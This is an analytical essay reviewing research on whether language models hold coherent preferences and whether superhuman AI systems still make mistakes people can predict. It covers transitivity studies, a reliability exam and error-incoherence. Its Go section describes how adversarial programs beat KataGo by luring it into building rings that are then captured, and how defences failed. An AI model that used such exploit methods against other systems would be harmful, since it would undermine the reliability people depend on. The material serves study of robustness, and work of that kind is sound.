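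### An athlete, an executive and an old woman

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the remaining inconsistencies. Seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters each compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which pedestrian a driverless car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers worded the questions in four ways, presented the items in both orders, and labelled them with random letters.

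They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If x should beat z at least 80 per cent of the time but does so only 65 per cent, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. They compared the average shortfall with the average shortfall in 1,000 simulated sets of answers, in which the chance of one item beating another depended only on the gap between their overall win rates. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was larger than noise could explain.

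For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No Thurstonian model with independent noise can produce this cycle. But the general result rules out less than Chawla and colleagues suggest, because they treat strong stochastic transitivity as a property of all Thurstonian models. It is guaranteed only if every item is equally noisy. The models in *Utility Engineering* allow some outcomes to be noisier than others, so they could account for some of the shortfall.

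The shortfall remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time. This doesn't rule out a bias towards whichever option comes first. Suppose x, y and z have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the first option shown gets a bonus of 1, and the odds of choosing one option over another are e raised to the difference in their totals. If the researchers take pairs from a list that runs z, x, y, the model's choices will look like this:

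| Comparison | Shown first | Chance of the better option | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | 88% | 69% |
| y against z | z | 50% | 69% |
| x against z | z | 73% | 84% |

In the fixed order, x beats z less often than it beats y, even though the model's ranking is consistent. Averaging over both orders removes this problem. But Chawla and colleagues also found the excess in data that combined both orders, so a constant bonus for the first option can't fully explain it.

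Their own explanation is that a model holds several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. Similarly, the votes of Bales's board could be cyclical even though each member's preferences were consistent. The number of rankings needed ranged from one to nearly five, though a few of the fits were unreliable. In most cases, several rankings predicted new choices at least as well as one. The improvement was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes.

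Some of these rankings reflect confused knowledge rather than competing values. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it forty-first of the 50 cities in its main ranking and third in two others, which together produced 41 per cent of its answers. A model with a single goal could still choose inconsistently if its beliefs varied like this.

Several rankings can't explain everything either. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, but when the wording and order were fixed, its shortfall was still typically about 3 percentage points larger than noise would produce. The position of the options might be the cause here.

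### Shares, risks and an option nobody should want

Models can rank options very consistently and still respond to details that shouldn't matter. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments described by expected return and risk. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

Every model preferred higher returns and lower risk. When a model's first two choices in a trio implied a ranking, its third choice agreed with that ranking at least 95 per cent of the time for 11 of the models, and always for four of those. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86 per cent. Random choices would agree half the time. The researchers could see the internal scores behind each choice for the seven open models, and a utility function with a single setting for risk aversion explained between 89 and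 98 per cent of the variation in these scores. This is close to what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, although the choices involved only two quantities.

These results combine both orders of the options. When the two options were identical, seven of the 12 models chose the same letter at least 99 per cent of the time, on average. This does no harm if the options are the same, but could matter if they are nearly the same.

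Buchanan and Foster also added a third investment that was worse than the other two. This should not change the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. That condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. They scored each model from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no change in the odds. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest average, 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.920, or a factor of less than 1.2.

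A model can get a low score without changing which investment it prefers. For example, the extra option might raise its odds of choosing x over y from 2:1 to 30:1. The score also penalises models whose choices depend more sharply on utility. The same change in utility shifts Gemma 4's log odds 38 times as far as Llama's, which may explain part of the difference between their scores.

### Does averaging create the consistency?

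Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that choices were much less orderly when they kept their results separate. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, such as physical care, loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, which made 60 sets of 21 choices.

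In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. The model followed a ranking at least 90 per cent of the time in only eight sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with ten of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and six reaching the 90 per cent level.

A pass rate of 36 out of 60 is less at odds with the rate in *Utility Engineering* than it first appears, because the test is strict. Seven principles form 35 trios, and a circular preference in any one of them is enough to fail the set. A model that chose at random would pass about once in 400 attempts. If each trio independently had a 1 per cent chance of being circular, about 70 per cent of sets would pass.

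This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that models draw on several rankings. If a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, every ranking it draws on must rate x worse than z, so the model must always judge x worse than z too. Only 13 of the 60 sets met the full version of this condition. But even if a mixture of rankings doesn't fit the choices exactly, it could still predict them better than a single ranking does.

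When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the sets that went into it. The averaging produced a consistency that the separate sets lacked. However, these averages combined different stories, and a model may have good reason to rank a serious betrayal and a trivial one differently. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, averaged over two orders of the same question.

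Order also had a large effect on its own. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the trios that were inconsistent with it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret these order effects as how a model expresses indifference when it must choose. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. In either order, it picked $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Across many models, treating order-dependent answers as ties also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. The moral rankings could fit this account too, because most were weak, and a small bias can easily overturn a weak preference. GPT-5.2, which had the most firm rankings, was also the most stable when the order changed.

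But picking the first option could also indicate a preferential gap. Adding a small sum to the $3,000 would distinguish a gap from indifference, but the other sums in the example are too far from $3,000 to do so. Averaging also records both as a tie. Since the model may answer only "A" or "B", it can't report that it is unable to compare the options. The method can therefore provide good evidence against circular preferences, but little evidence that preferences are complete.

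### What reasoning changes

Many of these experiments required an immediate answer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared models that reason before answering with models that don't in *Sparks of Rationality*. They tested each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms separately. For continuity, for instance, they offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.

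Models that reasoned obeyed the axioms more often, across different developers and sizes. But some questions included an instruction to maximise money, so a higher score may partly reflect an ability to calculate averages. A model also failed the completeness test if it changed its answer when the options were swapped, whereas *Utility Engineering* would count the same behaviour as indifference.

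Reasoning before answering doesn't remove all inconsistency. OLMo 3 7B, one of the reasoning models that Chawla and colleagues tested, had some of the largest shortfalls. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, when reasoning, switched sharply to a gamble once the gamble's average winnings exceeded the sure amount, but strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. That preference could come from pessimistic beliefs or from a rule like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, which ranks options by their worst case. When told to act as if it were afraid, the model stopped gambling almost entirely, so a utility function that describes a model well under one set of instructions may describe it badly under another.

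An expected-utility maximiser also needs coherent beliefs. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) compared models' forecasts of logically related events and found substantial contradictions, even in models that reasoned at length. In another study he cites, models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices. He found no study that tested whether a language model's choices fit one set of beliefs and one utility function together, although economists have had a suitable test since 2015.

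### Answers and actions

A model asked to choose between a kayak and a parrot receives neither, so its stated preference may not carry over to other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking models open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest models' rate is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but predictions based on the utilities would still often be wrong.

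In a further experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs of options rose from 73 to 91 per cent. Its answers to open-ended questions matched its new utilities 30 per cent of the time, so the training changed its choices between "A" and "B" much more reliably than it brought its other answers into line with those choices.

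Naming a painting is also just giving an answer, and none of these tests made a model bear the result of its choice. A test could do that by having the model spend a limited budget on a task and then finish the task with whatever it had bought. If a model's preferences about kayaks and parrots never affect anything, a cycle among them is one of the harmless inconsistencies that Yudkowsky accepted might persist.

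This also makes the consistency in *Utility Engineering* harder to explain by his argument. Developers don't lose money when a model is inconsistent about hypothetical kayaks, so they have no direct reason to correct it. The models may have learned consistent rankings from the people who wrote their training text, or consistency on tasks where mistakes lose money may have spread to questions where they don't. The experiments support his description of how strong systems will look, but they don't show that removing losses made the models consistent.

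### Is there a trend?

Of these studies, only *Utility Engineering* plots consistency against a measure of capability. Many of its 23 models are different sizes of the same few designs, so they are not independent tests. A weak model may also choose inconsistently because it misunderstands the questions. In that case, larger models would look more coherent simply because they understand the questions better.

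The other studies allow some rough comparisons between smaller and larger models from the same developer. These are the scores from Buchanan and Foster, where 1 is best:

| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Stability of odds when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.994, 1.000 | 0.920, 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | 0.957, 0.983 | 0.644, 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B | 0.986, 0.968 | 0.327, 0.122 |
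| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.586, 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857, 1.000 | 0.498, 0.503 |

The larger model was more transitive in three of the five pairs and less transitive in one, and both models scored perfectly in the other. The larger model's odds were less stable in four of the five pairs. Greater decisiveness may explain some of these drops in stability, but not the one between the two OpenAI models, where the larger model was slightly less decisive.

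The results from Chawla and colleagues are similarly mixed. This table gives the typical shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity beyond what noise would produce, in percentage points, for a fixed wording and order:

| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| City populations | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Moral dilemmas | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 8.6 |

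The newer and larger model did better in five of these six comparisons, but the newer Qwen did more than twice as badly on moral dilemmas. The models in each pair differ in age and training as well as size, so the table can't show which of these made the difference.

However, *Utility Engineering* found that when models chose between $1,000 immediately and another sum later, the choices of more capable models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, which can make preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent discounts this way by dividing the value of any payment by 1 + 0.1*n*, where *n* is the delay in months. It prefers $100 now to $108 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $98 to it. But it prefers $108 in 13 months to $100 in 12, because it values them at $47 and $45. If it is asked again a year later, it will switch to the $100. The experiment didn't test whether models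 actually reverse their choices as time passes, but if they do, the more capable ones would be more prone to doing so.

Circular preferences seem to become rarer as models improve, especially between the weakest models and moderately capable ones. The evidence doesn't establish that other inconsistencies follow the same trend, or that the trend continues once circular preferences are rare.

### An experiment that could settle it

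A better experiment would test models that differ only in size and amount of training, each with and without reasoning. Researchers would measure each model's capability on unrelated tasks and confirm that it understood the questions. The models would then make choices that affect their later options, for example by running a simulated workshop on a limited budget, where bad purchases leave less money for the next job.

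Prices would vary at random across a dozen materials, which would make GARP much harder to satisfy by accident than with two goods. Some purchases would be gambles. Researchers would vary the wording and order but analyse each version separately before averaging, and they would add small sums to one option to tell indifference from a preferential gap. They would also need many trials. If 300 independent trios contain no circles, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of circles is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trios.

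The workshop should include both daily purchases and rare choices, and both cheap and expensive mistakes. Yudkowsky's argument implies that as models become more capable, the money they lose through inconsistency will fall towards zero wherever the loss is worth preventing. Bales would expect the rare choices to stay inconsistent even in strong models. If Thornley is right that agents can avoid losses without complete preferences, the losses could disappear even though adding a small sum to one option still failed to settle some choices. If models draw on several rankings, a mixture of those rankings should still predict the strongest models' purchases better than any single utility function does.

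## Whether stronger systems still make mistakes that people can predict

A model can consistently rank options as different as kayaks and parrots and still make predictable mistakes. Yudkowsky's weaker claim is that as systems improve, people will no longer be able to identify such mistakes in advance. Board games are a good test of this because their rules define who has won.

### A plan that beats a superhuman Go program

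In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then tries out possible continuations. More search generally makes it stronger.

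In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs purely to beat KataGo. They expected this to be unusually hard, for a reason much like Yudkowsky's. KataGo's games against itself would probably have exposed any weakness that was easy to find, and training would have removed it.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. They then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. Yudkowsky would expect this, since the mistake was easy to foresee and fix.

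But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, they found a weakness that was much harder to remove. The new attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. These are its results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
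| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 steps, and it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer to run 10 million steps.

The attacker is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because it has learned a weakness in KataGo's play, which people can learn too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same strategy to beat several other leading Go programs.

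KataGo's estimates were also wrong in a predictable direction. In these games, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring. It won only 27 of the 1,000 games with 4,096 steps, so an observer who knew who the opponent was would have put its chance at about 3 per cent.

Beating KataGo this way is not a Dutch book, because the bookmaker would need to know about the weakness. KataGo might have coherent preferences about winning and still be wrong about rings. But it is not efficient relative to people who know the plan, even though it plays far better than they do.

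### Why rings are different

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. He gives the example of a rule that an eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real, and the group survives.

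Wu has also suggested that the network counts liberties in a way that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when it closes into a loop. In the discussion *Go has been un-solved*, a reader doubted that this fully explained the failure, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his theory, because KataGo handles them when there is no large loop and consistently fails when there is one.

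These shortcuts resemble the systematic errors that theorists of bounded rationality expect, and more search reduces the errors, as they would also expect. But a person can make the correction with little thought, and even a novice can learn to defend a ring. As with anchoring, limited computation explains the mistake only if the procedures available to the system don't include the easy correction. Wu thinks they don't, because people can pick up the idea from a few examples, while the network needs a great many.

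### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08 per cent of its practice games started from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of its games even when that version searched 4,096 steps per move. The retrained attacker still used a ring, in a slightly different way.

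Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One of their standards was that a program should not lose through blunders a human would avoid, which is close to Arbital's idea of efficiency. None of the defences met this standard.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style program's search steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
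| The same | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| A different network design, the transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds helped the program, which by the end beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. The attack using the long, thin ring won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 steps. But the defence didn't work well against new rings. To a person, the rings all look like much the same problem, and none is much harder to defend against than the others.

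The transformer tested one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's network processed the board in small neighbourhoods, so it might have learned a local rule that failed on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but it also lost to rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that share its blind spots.

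The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Wu reported, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, that the network's estimates for such positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The rule almost never matters, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so it is easier for search to catch.

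Rings are harder because there are so many kinds. They can be large or small, the group inside may or may not have an eye, and either group may be racing a third one for liberties. Wu compared this variety to that of ordinary fights in Go, which still trouble professionals after a lifetime of study. Self-play covers ordinary fights reasonably well but produces too few rings to learn from, and an attacker needs to find only one kind that works.

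In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there will always be some combination the network has not learned. KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its notice *Transformers are here* that they make fewer errors in complicated fights. The result for Tseng and colleagues' transformer suggests that the new design won't remove the weakness by itself.

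In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, he planned to avoid fights and hold on to territory. In the deciding game he began about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Someone could have predicted that this strategy would give him a chance, but the strategy didn't depend on predicting any particular mistake by KataGo.

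### What KataGo shows about the claim

KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people at something and still make mistakes there that people can predict. Its mistake is specific and loses whole games, and it remained after years of work by people who knew about it.

People found this weakness with a program's help, which a defender of Yudkowsky could point out in reply. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited it before they trained a program to do so. That training used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. But Yudkowsky's claim is about what people can predict, and people now have such programs to help them. A system may therefore have to be efficient relative to a person and a capable assistant together.

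A stronger reply is that KataGo can't repair itself. Its network doesn't change between games, so it can lose to the same plan a thousand times. Yudkowsky and Omohundro expected advanced agents to notice their losses and look for the cause. KataGo is more like the bird that attacked Omohundro's bumper, because little in its past had worked to remove its weakness. But Yudkowsky's argument also covers pressure from training, and KataGo had an enormous amount of training. The amount of optimisation evidently matters less than whether it covers the situation where the mistake occurs.

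Bales's view, that repair stops when the benefits no longer justify it, explains some of the failures. Few ordinary games contain large rings, so Wu had little reason to sacrifice KataGo's general strength to fix its play around them. The view doesn't explain why Tseng and colleagues also failed, since they made the repair their priority and played 18 per cent of each round's training games against the latest attacker.

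### An exam that people find easy

Language models have a much wider range of abilities than KataGo and far more varied training data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

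The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers scored the models on single tries, and also on whether they were right consistently across repeated tries and variants:

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96–98% |
| Right at least once in four tries within a family | 100% |
| Consistently right within a family | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best models could do every kind of task in the exam, but not every time. Weaker models were far less reliable, and the lowest consistent score was 18.6 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with questions about text and symbols.

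The gap between single and consistent scores doesn't show whether a model's errors are predictable. Suppose a test groups questions into families of four variants, and a model that tries each variant once is right 97 per cent of the time. If its errors are random, it will get all four right in 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent, of families. A second model always fails one particular variant in 12 per cent of families and never fails otherwise. It is also right 97 per cent of the time, and gets all four right in 88 per cent of families. The two models' scores are almost the same, but an observer who had watched the second model could predict all its mistakes.

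People could have predicted the type of failure on the exam, but predicting which question a model will fail is much harder. Kelly and colleagues began with simple errors that users had shared on social media, and a prediction that the next wrong answer will involve vision should be right about three times in four. A prediction that one of the best models will fail a given question on its next try will be wrong at least 96 times in 100, on average.

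The researchers also found many of the failures by trial. They wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. This selection makes the exam harder for models than a random set of easy questions, so its error rates are a poor measure of how often models fail at everyday tasks.

The five models used to select the questions dated from before the summer of 2026, and one failure by any of them was enough to include a question. The best of the five may therefore have done nearly as well as the newer models that scored 96 to 98 per cent in November, so those scores don't show that newer models had overcome most of the failures people had found.

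Visual errors are also a special case for Yudkowsky's argument. A person who can see four mugs in a picture has information that a model with poor vision lacks, like the observer who had secretly counted the crates. The person can predict the model's error, so the model is not efficient relative to them. But the error is a failure of perception rather than coherence, because the model's answer may be perfectly reasonable given what it has extracted from the picture, and more thought won't supply the missing information.

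### Two ways of being wrong 40 per cent of the time

To find out whether a model's errors are systematic, researchers have to ask it the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this at least 30 times for most questions. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

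error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

Suppose two systems each get 40 per cent of the questions on a test wrong, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. One fails the same questions every time. The other has a 40 per cent chance of failing each question on each attempt, so its average score on every question is 0.6. That is 0.4 short of a perfect score, so its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

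| System | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same questions | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fails every question at random | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24/0.40 = 0.6 |

Error-incoherence is a share, so it can rise while a system improves. If the second system cuts its failure rate to 10 per cent, its variance falls to 0.09 and its bias² to 0.01. Its error-incoherence is then 0.9, even though its results vary less than before.

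### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder questions

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about how an AI should behave. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the measure that compares probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

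On every task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Answers to open-ended safety questions, which have no agreed correct answer, also varied more when the reasoning was longer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy.

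In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point. Their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

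"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of the wrong goal. There are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

Error-incoherence measures how much variance contributes to a system's errors, whereas Yudkowsky and Bales use "incoherence" to describe a system's preferences. A system with circular preferences may give the same answers every time, so that none of its error comes from variance, while one with coherent preferences but imprecise information about the world may give different wrong answers each time. Error-incoherence therefore doesn't show whether a system has a consistent goal.

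Difficulty may also explain much of the trend with reasoning length, because models reason longer about harder questions. A capable model may get an easy question wrong mainly because it has learned something false, which it will repeat every time, whereas on a hard question it may be guessing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty. To separate the two, they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although they were correct about as often as the shorter ones.

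Even this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation. A model may reason for longer on an attempt because that attempt started badly. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The experiments also provide little evidence about failures caused by a badly chosen reward. Nearly all the tasks had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues thought that training had not given the models a goal meaningfully different from those targets. The researchers expect systematic error to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

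### Random errors and predictable ones

People can't correct for errors that vary at random from one attempt to the next, because such errors have no consistent direction. High error-incoherence may therefore be compatible with Yudkowsky's weaker claim. It counts more heavily against the idea that a powerful system steadily pursues a single goal, because a system whose attempts go wrong in many different ways does not look like it is doing that.

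People can sometimes suggest a better method even when they can't predict a system's answer. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each attempt by the system has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. If the system answers five times and takes the majority, it will be right about 68 per cent of the time. An observer can recommend this without seeing the question. If five attempts are worth the computation, a system that makes only one is not instrumentally efficient, even if its answers are unpredictable.

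Hägele and colleagues confirmed on o4-mini that averaging more attempts reduces variance proportionally but leaves bias unchanged. Developers can build averaging into a system, so variation may be easier to remove than a systematic blind spot like KataGo's. But a system that acts in the world often can't make several attempts, for example if the first one sends a payment or deletes a file.

Yudkowsky described a loophole in which people can't predict any particular inconsistency in a system but still forecast its behavior better by treating it as erratic. He knew of no relevant case, but language models on long, hard tasks may also be an example. Someone who assumed that a model's failures all served one hidden goal would expect repeated attempts to fail in the same way, and would often be wrong.

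### Observations that would separate the views

A test of these views needs predictions written down before the system acts, including the wrong answer or bad move that the observer expects. The following results would be informative:

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: strong optimisation removes the mistakes people can name | Named mistakes become rarer in each stronger system, including mistakes of kinds that training did not target | A system that can study and change itself keeps losing to the same human plan |
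| Bounded rationality: limited computation leaves systematic shortcuts | Named mistakes persist, and become rarer when the system has more time per decision | They persist when a correction is cheap and available to the system |
| Bales: repair stops when it no longer pays | Mistakes persist mainly where they are rare or cheap | Mistakes that people exploit often and at great expense persist just as long |
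| Hägele and colleagues: failures on hard tasks are mostly erratic | Repeated attempts by stronger models go wrong in different ways | Repeated attempts keep ending in the same unintended result |

Checking Thornley's view requires the test with small added sums, because an agent can have gaps in its preferences without making mistakes. Shah's objection would gain support if observers who didn't know a system's goal could not agree beforehand on which of its actions would be mistakes.

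Google DeepMind has launched an exam that could serve as part of this test. It opened with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks on which leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If entrants also had to submit the wrong answer they expected before any model had seen the question, the organisers could count how many failures people had predicted. They could then repeat the questions on each new generation of models, adding new variants to catch fixes that work only for the original wording.
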